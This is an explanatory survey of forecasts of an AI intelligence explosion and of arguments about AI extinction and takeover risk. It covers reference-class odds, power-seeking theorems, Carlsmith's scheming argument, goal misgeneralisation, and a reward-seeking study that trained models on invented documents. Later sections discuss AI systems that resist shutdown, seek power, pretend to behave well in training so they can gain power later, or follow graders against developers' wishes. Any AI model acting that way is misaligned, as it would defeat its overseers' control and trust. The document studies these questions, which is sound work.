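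Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump and no lasting change in the pace of progress, so the case for a lasting change depends on Anthropic's unreleased models.

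Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the work of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that software must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double, because better software is only one source of progress. Labour is only one input to better software, and if experiments matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. The required increase is larger still because new ideas get harder to find when researchers use them up faster. Cotra therefore guesses that AI makes each Anthropic researcher about ten times as productive, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff report informally.

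Self-reports are weak evidence for a number like that. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers typically said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them. Controlled trials can instead underestimate the gain. In February, METR (2026) reported that its trial was missing the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, so the measured gain was probably too low.

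### What forecasters did with the new evidence

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project calculated that a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive one.

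All the forecasters in the group now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By that they mean roughly an AI good enough that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They used several methods to date it:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating the quality of AI research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
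| Extrapolating how much AI speeds up software research per point on a benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extrapolating workers' own reports of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
| Keeping only the runs of the group's model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the methods rely on overlapping evidence, much of it from Anthropic. The last method also keeps only the runs that match an observation to which the model gave less than a 4% chance. Its weakness is that it assumes the world is on one of the model's rare fast paths, when the model could instead be wrong. Lifland and colleagues also looked for errors in the model but reached no strong conclusions about what had gone wrong. When they further required the runs to match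 a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later.

The group recommends an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and its later work *AI 2040* describes what that agreement might look like. The 2027 forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, so following this advice would make them impossible to test.

### What Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about

In a conversation that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about the chance of a software-only explosion within three years. Erdil, one of the economists who reviewed the case for explosive growth and now a researcher at Google DeepMind, put it at 10 to 20%. Kokotajlo put it above 50%, and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027.

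The two agreed that this difference is not huge and that the world needs a plan either way. Moving from 15% to 55% requires evidence that is about seven times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. METR's report could be evidence that strong only if its redacted parts are as persuasive as METR suggests.

Erdil accepts that AI can speed up research but doubts that the loop would continue through many orders of magnitude on a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data. AI's effect on today's pace of research doesn't settle this, because a loop with an $r$ of 0.7 also starts with a burst of progress when AI joins the research, then slows down. Several measurements would give more direct evidence.

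Davidson's fixed-compute test is the simplest. If a company used its latest methods each year to train a model at the previous year's scale, and published the gains along with its research inputs, outsiders could estimate $r$ without the distortion from growing computing power. An estimate near 2 would count against Erdil's view, and one near 0.5 would count against Kokotajlo's.

A second test would vary the amount of computing power that automated researchers get for experiments. If a tenfold cut barely slowed them, labour could replace experiments and computing power would be a weak bottleneck. If the cut stopped most of their progress, a fixed supply of chips would probably severely limit the feedback loop. Companies could run this test on small projects now, though the results might not hold for their largest models.

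Data could be a bottleneck too. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study, funded by Patel, of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement than better designs did. But Patel found that the data had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic data, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. AI systems that automated AI research could presumably do that work too, so the study is weaker support for Erdil than it first appears. A useful check would be whether models trained mostly on such data keep improving at tasks that nobody designed the data for, such as learning an unfamiliar video game.

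The two men also make clearly different forecasts for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Erdil thinks full automation will most likely come around 2040. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, he had predicted that an AI able to do everything a remote worker does would arrive around 2045.

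The measurements of $r$ could come sooner than that, but AI companies hold nearly all the data. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's report targeted information that could speed up other AI developers. A company that knew $r$ precisely would have the same reason to keep it private.

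## Borrowing odds from past species, inventions and disasters

AI companies keep most of the data on the feedback loop private, but anyone can look up how many large animals died out after people reached their continent, or how many frightening inventions have ended in disaster. In 2023, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff used records like these in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* to estimate how superhuman AI would affect humanity. He put the chance that it causes human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, and the share of humanity's present resources it would control between 5% and 60%.

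He meant these figures as priors for each forecaster to adjust, and he has said that his own final probabilities are higher. The figures also assume that superhuman AI exists. His tables count the fifty-year risks from when it arrives, so the fifty years would end in 2070 only if it arrived around the time he was writing.

### Six kinds of past case

Freitas-Groff compared the arrival of superhuman AI with the emergence of newly capable species, known threats of extinction, the growth of governments and corporations, earlier inventions, accidents involving AI, and defective products. He used governments and corporations only to estimate control. The other five classes give these estimates for extinction within fifty years:

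| Reference class | Lowest and highest estimate | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Known extinction threats | 0 to 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| AI incidents | 0 to 0.104% | 0.072% | 0.139% |
| Product defects | 1 in 5 billion to 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.065% |

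The row for AI incidents contains a mistake, because its geometric mean is higher than its highest estimate. The maximum looks like a ten-year figure left in the fifty-year table. His highest yearly rate would add up to about 0.52% over fifty years.

The known threats include asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and biological attacks. He used them partly because the case for AI extinction consists mostly of arguments, and people have argued that these threats could cause extinction too. Extinction is also hard to cause by any means, since almost everyone has to die at about the same time. But he thinks the figures for this class are probably too low, because an AI, unlike an asteroid, might have goals that give it a reason to go after the survivors.

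The arithmetic mean for species is about 1,200 times the one for known threats, so the combined estimate depends heavily on how the two are weighted. With 90% of the weight on species and 10% on known threats, the combined chance of extinction is 6%. Swapping the weights reduces it to 0.67%. He gave species the most weight, known threats the next most and the other classes far less, which produced an overall arithmetic mean of 3.75%.

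For AI incidents, he fitted curves to the recorded deaths and extended them to estimate the chance of an accident that kills eight billion people. A normal distribution (a bell curve) puts that chance at zero, while a Pareto distribution, which makes enormous accidents much more likely, puts it as high as 1 in 10,000 a year. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit to the data.

The odds of an AI incident also depend on whether one case is a single company or all the companies together. About 11% of major AI companies had experienced a critical incident, such as one that killed or nearly killed many people. If the histories of all the major companies ran again independently, the chance of at least one critical incident would be 65%. If each new AI system adds a separate risk, a world with many such systems is more dangerous than a world with one.

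The estimates for product defects range almost as widely as those for species. Manufacturers recall 58.5% of car models within fifty years, while the estimated chance of dying from contaminated meat is about 1 in 5 billion. We can't tell from recall records which of these cases is more like a flaw in a superintelligence.

### Which species are comparable

Between about 40,000 and 4,000 years ago, half of all megafauna species (very large animals such as mammoths) died out soon after people arrived. If humans are the only comparable species, that gives a 50% chance of extinction. Counting genera (groups of related species) instead of species raises it to 67%.

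Freitas-Groff also tried broader classes. Humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and as far as he knows the others have never driven another species to extinction. Dividing 50% by eight gives 6.25% for a typical great ape. Dividing it by the roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.11% for a typical primate.

All three figures come from the same fossils. People who fear superintelligence expect it to be exceptional in the way that humans are, so they have no reason to include gorillas in the average. He accepts that the threat from AI could be larger than his averages suggest, since the one species that caused mass extinctions is also the most intelligent.

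He then had to combine the estimates. The arithmetic mean of 50%, 6.25% and 0.11% is 18.8%, mostly because of the 50%. The geometric mean of the odds, which gives very small estimates much more influence, corresponds to a probability of 4%. For his full set of species estimates, the arithmetic mean is 6.69% and the geometric mean gives 0.524%, a difference of nearly 13 times. The study is also inconsistent about these figures, since the body of the document gives 8.24% and 0.907% for the same two averages.

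These estimates come from rival comparisons, so a forecaster who gives each comparison some probability of being the right one should use the arithmetic mean rather than the geometric mean. The geometric mean is a reasonable way to pool several people's noisy judgements of the same quantity.

The forecast also depends on whether pace is measured by years or by the amount of thinking done. People took thousands of years to kill off the megafauna, and an AI that took as many years would cause almost no extinctions in the first fifty. But he estimated that an AI could match all of humanity's past thinking, measured in computations, well within fifty years. He gave some weight to both measures.

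Differences within the class may be more informative than its average. In the Americas and Australia, where people arrived suddenly, 62% to 80% of megafauna died out, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for much longer. This is some evidence that a sudden intelligence explosion would be more dangerous than a gradual one, although it comes from only a few continents.

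Some readers thought other human species would be a closer comparison than mammoths. He counted about 18 species in the human genus, of which one, the Neanderthals, may have died out because of modern humans. That is about 6%, but he left this figure out because the causes of extinction are so unclear.

### No extinctions in 81 inventions

Freitas-Groff went through a list of historic inventions and picked out those he could imagine leading to something like extinction. None of them has caused it. He combined this record with a prior because a frequency of zero, taken literally, would mean that no future invention could cause extinction, which is far too strong a conclusion.

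Suppose every threatening invention has the same unknown chance of causing extinction. A common way to describe beliefs about an unknown chance is a Beta distribution, which has two settings, $a$ and $b$. They work like $a$ imaginary extinctions and $b$ imaginary survivals added to the real record. After $n$ inventions and no extinctions, the estimate for the next invention is

$$\frac{a}{a+b+n}$$

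His count of individual inventions corresponds to an $n$ of 81. Three priors then give these answers:

| Prior | Estimate with no record | Estimate after 81 inventions and no extinctions |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 1.2% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0.61% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 10% | 0.12% |

Beta(1, 1) applies the principle of indifference by treating every possible chance from 0 to 1 as equally probable. The result, $1/(n+2)$, is known as Laplace's rule of succession. Beta(0.5, 0.5), called the Jeffreys prior, gives the same answer whether a forecaster expresses ignorance in terms of probabilities or odds. The third prior suits someone who thought from the start that such an invention had only a 10% chance of causing extinction.

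The estimates differ by a factor of ten even though they use the same record. The number of inventions appears only in the denominator, and because the record contains no extinctions, the numerator comes entirely from the prior. Ten times as many safe inventions would cut each estimate to about a tenth, but the estimates would still differ by about a factor of ten.

The prior would matter much less if there were a few past cases to count. If 5 of 30 major inventions had transformed the world, the formula for the chance that the next one will would become $(a+5)/(a+b+30)$, and the same three priors would give 18.8%, 17.7% and 16.5%. That is one reason to trust a borrowed estimate of transformation more than a borrowed estimate of extinction.

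The estimate depends as much on how inventions are counted as on the prior. Grouping threatening inventions into distinct categories left only about nine, and the Jeffreys prior then gave 5%. A third way of counting left about seven, and the same prior gave 6.33%. Laplace's rule with the shortest list gives 11%, about 90 times the estimate from the third prior with the longest list.

He also calculated an upper bound that needs no prior. If each of 81 inventions had a 5.5% chance of causing extinction, humanity would have had only a 1% chance of surviving them all, so the average risk per invention was probably below 5.5%. With nine categories instead of 81 inventions, the same reasoning rules out only risks above 40% per category.

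Even this bound has a weakness, because anyone alive to count past inventions will find that none of them killed everyone, however high the risk was. He raises this problem for natural threats and thinks it matters less for recent man-made ones. The bound also assumes that superhuman AI is no more dangerous than earlier inventions, which is what people disagree about.

### The outside view and its limits

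Psychologists call a forecast based on the record of similar cases an outside view, and one based on the details of the case itself an inside view. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that the outside view is much more likely to be realistic when people apply both with equal skill. Robin Hanson, whose growth modes are an outside view of the economy, has long urged forecasters to take an outside view of AI.

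In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, part of a mailing-list exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky (2005) argued that no past situation is similar enough to AI for an outside view to work. He said the outside view requires cases that arise independently from the same process, or very nearly so, like repeated rolls of one die. He thought that people who use looser analogies tend to choose them after deciding what the answer should be. Hanson objected that the article they were discussing had set no such requirement.

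In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky answers a blogger who had classed the intelligence explosion with beliefs that a new world is coming, which have an alleged success rate of 0%. Hanson would group it with the rise of farming and industry, while Yudkowsky would group self-improving AI with the few great changes in how anything gets designed or improved. Yudkowsky called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis".

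His own test was that an outside view works when you have a dozen examples that resemble the new case as closely as they resemble one another, as when you estimate how long your Christmas shopping will take. A class can pass that test by being very broad, but then it is of little use. The species class includes both the plant-eating mammals that people brought to islands, which drove no birds to extinction, and the humans who wiped out the mammoths. A superintelligence might fall somewhere in between, but there was already little doubt that it would fall within a range as wide as 0 to 67%.

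Freitas-Groff accepts that people can play reference class tennis but does not think this makes the method useless. He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, and that listing them all shows which ones a forecaster has to rely on to get a high or low number. This is a good defence of using the list to check other people's forecasts, but a less convincing defence of the averages, because he set the weights by his own judgement.

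Yudkowsky preferred to reason from underlying causes rather than from reference classes. Critics asked whether this does any better than chance over decades, and one suggested comparing old forecasts made by each method. Without such a comparison, the failure of reference classes is no reason to trust a causal argument.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past frequencies, a reliable theory or a good forecasting record. They argue that none of these is available for human extinction caused by AI.

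Narayanan and Kapoor accept that similarity to past cases is a matter of degree. Car insurers can choose different sets of drivers and get estimates that differ by perhaps 20%, which is good enough for setting premiums. Extinction from AI is much less like any past case. The deaths of mammoths give no information about whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it, which they think are the main uncertainties. The objection has less force against Freitas-Groff on whether people will build a superintelligence, since his estimates assume that superhuman AI arrives.

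A theory can make up for a missing historical record, as it does with asteroids. Nobody has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Forecasters have no comparable theory of how people will develop and govern AI.

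That leaves the forecaster's own record. But experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records, disagree by orders of magnitude about the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the usual scores barely penalize exaggerating rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the better forecaster would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score.

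They conclude that such exaggeration is impossible to detect in practice, but their setup makes detection unusually hard. If both people forecast the same events, their scores differ only on the rare ones, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough to detect the exaggeration. Looking at the low forecasts separately takes even fewer. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events that are really one-in-a-million, almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that.

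Their other point about track records is harder to answer. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it, because being good at forecasting elections doesn't obviously make someone good at forecasting alien landings. Skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to superintelligence either.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using such probabilities to restrict what people may do, since a democratic government owes the public a justification. They don't object to the probabilities in principle, or to companies using them. They think restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and would reject them in favour of policies that help even if that risk is negligible.

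A reader of their essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. They answered that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That may be a fair rule for lawmaking, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

Some people think a precise estimate is unnecessary. The essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that precautions are justified if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people develop a technology that humanity might well not survive. Narayanan and Kapoor object that even a 1% risk of billions of deaths seems to justify drastic measures, so it matters a great deal whether the true figure is 1% or 0.01%. The essay's argument is strongest for safety research and precautions with few downsides. It is much weaker for stopping AI development, where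 the downsides are large enough that the size of the risk matters.

Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, gives a more sympathetic reply. She disagrees strongly with them about the danger from AI, but fears that governments that relied less on established science would be more likely to ban vaccines than to make good AI rules. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, and scientists took about eighty years to reach anything like a consensus. She worries that there may be less time with AI. She hopes research on current systems can produce enough agreement to support serious technical standards before it is too late.

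The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi rejects forecasts of superintelligence more completely. She calls the claim that AI will probably be smarter than people by 2030 baseless, because nobody can specify the operations a machine would need to carry out to build a smarter one. Häggström (2026) replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* that, by this standard, nobody could forecast any invention before knowing how to build it, yet Tsiolkovsky foresaw space rockets four decades early. This reply works against Hattiangadi but doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because Tsiolkovsky had a theory of rockets to calculate from.

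### Default scepticism

People who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming also base their odds on the past. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) calls one of their arguments default scepticism. The argument is that "crazy things rarely happen", and people who expect superintelligence soon are predicting the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years, so they need extraordinary evidence.

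How strong the evidence for another jump in economic growth must be depends on whether we measure history in years or in doublings of output. Hanson's history of the world economy contains two jumps in the growth rate, to farming and to industry. Two jumps in two million years is one per 100,000 decades, so a forecaster who starts from that rate needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 100,000 to reach even odds. But output has doubled only about 27 times over that period, and the last doubling took about twenty years. Counting by doublings therefore gives about a 4% chance of a jump in the next decade, which lowers the required ratio to about 25.

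Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, but he knows of no decisive argument for their position. He thinks they must therefore accept that the other side could be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. He also concedes that superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of a success at the International Mathematical Olympiad that it achieved on time, in July 2025.

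He adds that the sceptical arguments show at most that people are wrong about speed and scale. AI might still improve itself and change the world in the direction they describe, but more slowly than they expect. Small chances also add up over time, which supports his view. If the chance of a jump in growth is 4% in each decade, the chance of at least one within two centuries is about 56%.

Default scepticism applies to whether an explosion will happen soon, but it provides no odds for what would follow. Someone could think an explosion very unlikely this century and still agree with Yudkowsky that one would kill everyone.

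### Control without extinction

Freitas-Groff was most surprised by how much higher his figures for control were than his figures for extinction. His overall means were about 16% to 26% for control, compared with 0.03% to 4% for extinction. These are his fifty-year estimates of control:

| Reference class | What stands in for control by AI | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
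| Newly capable species | Share of land, living matter and other resources taken | 5.99% | 0.014% |
| Governments and corporations | Share of spending, assets, jobs and citizens | 20% | 29.4% |
| Major inventions | Chance of transforming the world | 13.7% | 9.2% |
| Current AI | Share of the economy automated | 30.5% | 55.8% |

The arithmetic mean for current AI can't be right, since it is below 34.3%, the lowest estimate he gives for that class.

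Some gap between the odds of AI control and the odds of extinction is almost inevitable, because in most scenarios where an AI kills everyone, it also ends up with everyone's resources, and it could take those resources without killing anyone. But the size of the gap depends on the choice of reference class. For species, the class he trusts most, the arithmetic mean is slightly lower for control than for extinction.

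The large figures come from the other classes, where he defined control loosely. He counted the 99.9% of people who are citizens of a state as an example of control by governments, although many of those citizens can vote their government out. Machines could likewise do most of the work in an economy while its owners still gave the orders. He told a reader that his range for control measures how much of the future will depend on what AI systems do, and that people might still decide what those systems do. He guessed that AI would erode human autonomy over roughly 10% of the future.

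The finding is still useful with that broader meaning. Powerful newcomers have often taken a large share of the world's resources, so a forecast that AI will do so has precedent. Several past inventions transformed the world, and none ended humanity.

To get a chance of extinction above 50% from these records, a forecaster has to treat humans as the only comparable species or count any recall of a car model as a catastrophe. To get a chance below 1 in 10,000, the forecaster has to assume that a superintelligence is much like an asteroid or a germ in having no goals of its own.

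## Assigning probabilities to what a superintelligence would want

If a superintelligence has goals of its own, a forecaster can try to assign probabilities to them directly. The simplest way is to compare how many possible goals there are of each kind. *Counting arguments in AI safety* sets out the argument that a superintelligence will have one of a vast number of possible goals, only a tiny fraction of which are compatible with human survival. On this argument, unless there is good reason to think that training steers it towards one of those few, its goal will probably be incompatible with human survival.

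Most goals plausibly leave no room for human welfare, but counting goals does not establish how probable they are. If there are infinitely many goals of both kinds, as there may be, "most" has no fixed meaning. For example, half of all whole numbers seem to be even if you list them in the usual order. If you list them as 2, 4, 1, 6, 8, 3 and so on, about two-thirds of any long stretch from the start are even, although the list still includes every number. A forecaster therefore needs a probability measure, a rule that gives each set of goals its share of the total probability. The simple argument uses the principle of indifference, treating all goals as equally probable.

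### Equal odds over which possibilities?

Indifference gives a different answer if the forecaster applies it to outcomes instead of goals. If the possible outcomes are that people flourish after an intelligence explosion or that they don't, equal odds give flourishing a probability of 1/2. If the outcomes are that people flourish, survive in poor conditions, or die out, flourishing gets 1/3. Dividing flourishing into a version where people are in charge and one where AI systems are makes four outcomes, and the probability of flourishing returns to 1/2. A forecaster who instead counts a million goals, only one of which suits people, gets one in a million.

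The partition problem is that someone who knows nothing about an outcome has no reason to choose one partition, or way of dividing the possibilities into cases that don't overlap, over another. The problem doesn't arise with dice because, as the philosopher of science John Norton notes in *Problems for Probability*, we make sure they are perfect cubes and roll them vigorously. Nobody has done anything similar for the goals of AI systems.

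Bas van Fraassen, another philosopher, devised an example that shows how general the problem is. Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* presents it with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If every length is equally probable, the chance that the next cube has a side shorter than 1 cm is 1/2. If every volume is equally probable, the chance is 1/8, because such a cube has a volume below 1 cubic centimetre and the largest possible volume is 8. If every face area is equally probable, the chance is 1/4.

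The same thing happens if we measure how much a superintelligence cares about people by the share of its resources it leaves them. Suppose people would live well with at least a millionth. If every share from zero to one is equally probable, people almost certainly live well. If the share lies between a trillionth and one, and every tenfold range is equally probable, the chance is 50%. If the shares go down to $10^{-60}$ instead, the chance is 10%.

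The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed solving this problem by applying the principle of indifference only to the quantity that explains the others. If a worker at the cube factory turns a dial that sets the length of the side, we should spread the probability evenly over lengths. For an AI system, this rule would favour counting goals only if goals explain the system's behaviour, and people disagree about whether they do.

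### The power-seeking theorem

A more careful version of the argument considers how many goals would give an agent a reason to keep its options open, rather than how many are good for people. Bostrom's informal argument included this point, and Turner and colleagues (2021) proved a theorem about it for Markov decision processes in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In these simplified worlds, an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects the most reward over time.

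Consider an agent that can either shut down or stay on. If it stays on, it can then move to any of $n$ other end states and remain there. It cares only about the end state. We draw the reward for each of the $n+1$ end states independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have no chance of happening. By symmetry, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is best with probability $1/(n+1)$, so

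$$P(\text{staying on is best}) = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

With one alternative to shutdown, staying on has a 50% chance of being best. With nine alternatives the chance is 90%, and with 99 it is 99%. The agent in this example has no desire to survive. It usually stays on because shutting down would prevent it from reaching the end state it likes most.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as roughly how well it could do from there, averaged over reward functions. If the rewards in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutting down is worth 0.5 on average, whereas the best of nine alternatives is worth 0.9. They also show that the theorem isn't true by definition. In one of their small examples, an action that leads to a power of 3/4 is optimal less often than one that leads to a power of 2/3.

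The theorem does not require independent rewards. It starts with any reward function and considers every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. If one action leaves open all the options that another does, or an exact copy of them, plus some more, then under suitable conditions the first action is optimal for at least half of the shuffled versions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result beyond optimal agents to any way of making decisions that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes.

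Inferring "probably" from "most shuffled versions" uses indifference again, because it treats the shuffled versions as equally likely. Developers don't pick a reward function by shuffling. Suppose there is a 90% chance that training produces an agent that prefers to shut down when told to, and a 10% chance that it produces one with random rewards. The probability that the agent resists is just under 10% if there are 999 alternatives to shutdown, and 9% if there are nine. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how well training works.

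The probability also depends on how the forecaster describes the end states, and the theorem doesn't determine which description is right. Someone who sorts the nine alternatives into three broad kinds, and draws a reward for each kind, gets 75% instead of 90%.

The theorem also does not show that a trained system will have a goal of this sort. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicted that trained systems will tend to seek power "insofar as" they optimise the reward function they were trained on. But a system can instead learn habits that earned reward in training without planning to maximise reward. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad separates two claims that Bostrom conflated. The first is that certain things would help an agent reach its goal, and the second is that the agent is therefore likely to pursue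 them. For example, a billion pounds would help most people do more of what they want, but few organise their lives around getting it.

Keeping options open is a very mild kind of power. An agent that avoids shutdown in a model with ten states harms nobody, because the model contains no people. To argue from this result to human extinction, a forecaster must add people to the model and explain why the agent's best plan would harm them.

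### Gallow's weaker biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires about how the world turns out are drawn at random, and uses decision theory to find which choices it would tend to make. He finds that it would tend to choose options that leave less up to chance, to preserve its present desires, and to choose options that allow more choices later. He finds no such tendency towards gathering resources or improving itself, and concludes that the three tendencies he did find give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

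The tendency to avoid chance is the least obvious of these. Suppose an agent chooses between one option with a certain outcome and two gambles, each with four equally likely outcomes. The value of every outcome is drawn from the same bell curve. A gamble is worth the average of its outcomes, and averages vary less than single values, so the certain option is more likely than either gamble to be the best, and also to be the worst. It is best about 40% of the time, compared with 33% if the three options were alike. This figure stays below 50% however many outcomes the gambles have.

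It isn't clear whether this bias is bad for people. An attempt to seize control of the world could fail in many ways, so an agent that prefers certainty has some reason to avoid it. But shutting down also leaves a lot to chance, because people then decide what happens, so the agent has some reason to avoid that too. The bias towards having more choices later is the same effect as in the shutdown example, and it can be strong when one option leaves many more later choices than another. Gallow's result is mainly a reason to doubt that random desires would produce Bostrom's whole list.

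Researchers disagree even about whether a superintelligence would preserve its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can be perfectly rational about means and ends without protecting its goals. If they're right, a forecaster can't count on a superintelligence keeping the goal it starts with, whether good or bad for people.

### What the same argument predicts about ordinary neural networks

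Training doesn't draw goals at random, and in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) try to show how badly a forecast can fail if the forecaster assumes it does. They criticize an argument in *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith's report on AI systems that behave well in training because they want to gain power later. The argument is that these "schemers" can have a very wide range of goals and still earn high reward, while a system that behaves well for other reasons needs fairly specific ones. In this sense there are "more" schemers, so, the argument goes, we should expect training to produce one, other things equal.

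Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers, including pairs it had never seen. It was trained on only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. About $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ different functions from pairs to the 19,999 possible sums give the right answer for all 992, and one of these picked uniformly at random would get about one in 20,000 of the other sums right. By this reasoning, the network should have learned nothing about addition beyond its examples.

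Other researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on new ones, and found many such networks close to the good ones that ordinary training reaches. Counting solutions fails because it doesn't account for ordinary training being much more likely to reach some solutions than others.

Carlsmith prefers a more careful version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility that training selects a schemer deserves "substantive weight" unless we have some further reason to think it wouldn't. He admits that the argument is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope reply that one could just as easily say there are lots of ways to fail at addition.

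Their comparison shows that it is wrong to assign equal probability to every function, or every goal, that fits the training data. It is much weaker evidence that training finds the goals developers intend. Researchers could see when a network failed on new sums, and they kept the methods that worked. But a system that wants its developers' approval and one that wants what its developers want may give the same answers on every test. If they do, good behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them, so under Bayes' rule it doesn't change their relative probabilities.

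In a well-known case of training producing the wrong goal, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right, and ignored the coin when they moved it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this kind of failure across more than 100 training sequences and more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drive what agents do in new settings. Training is therefore more likely to produce some goals than others that fit the same rewards, but the likelier goals needn't be the ones we intended.

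Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI system has a goal separate from its behaviour. They compare it to a frog that snaps at flies. Natural selection can't favour a frog that aims at flies over one that aims at small black dots, and they think nothing in the frog determines which it is aiming at. The frog only needs to behave the right way in the situations it is likely to meet. They expect AI systems to work similarly, as collections of habits that training has shaped, because a general-purpose planner that could be given any goal would be hard to learn.

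If they are right, Huemer's rule doesn't support counting goals, because behaviour comes before goals in the order of explanation. But a superintelligence would meet situations unlike anything in its training, and would create many of them itself. Its behaviour in those situations would matter however we described its goals, just as a frog on a lawn full of black pellets could starve if it snapped at pellets instead of food.

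Carlsmith also discusses the argument that schemers can have simpler goals than well-behaved systems, and that training favours simplicity. Belrose and Pope object that "simple" can mean too many things. If it means having a short description, which goals are simple depends on the language used to describe them, as it does for the ideal learner in the DeepMind study. If it means whatever training tends to produce, we have to find out by experiment which goals those are.

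### Measuring what training rewards

The coin game was one such experiment. More recently, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automated grader usually scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A reward-seeking model does what it believes the grader rewards, even if its users or developers want something else. When the grader rewards what developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like a well-meaning one.

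The study separates the two by changing what a model believes. The team trained two copies of the same model on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. One set of documents implied that graders reward a certain style of code and that OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite style. The other set reversed the two. If the first copy then uses the graders' style much more often than the second copy does, the model is following its beliefs about the grader:

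$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader likes the style}) - \text{rate}(\text{leaders like the style})$$

They could have put the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model might not believe it, or might recognise a test.

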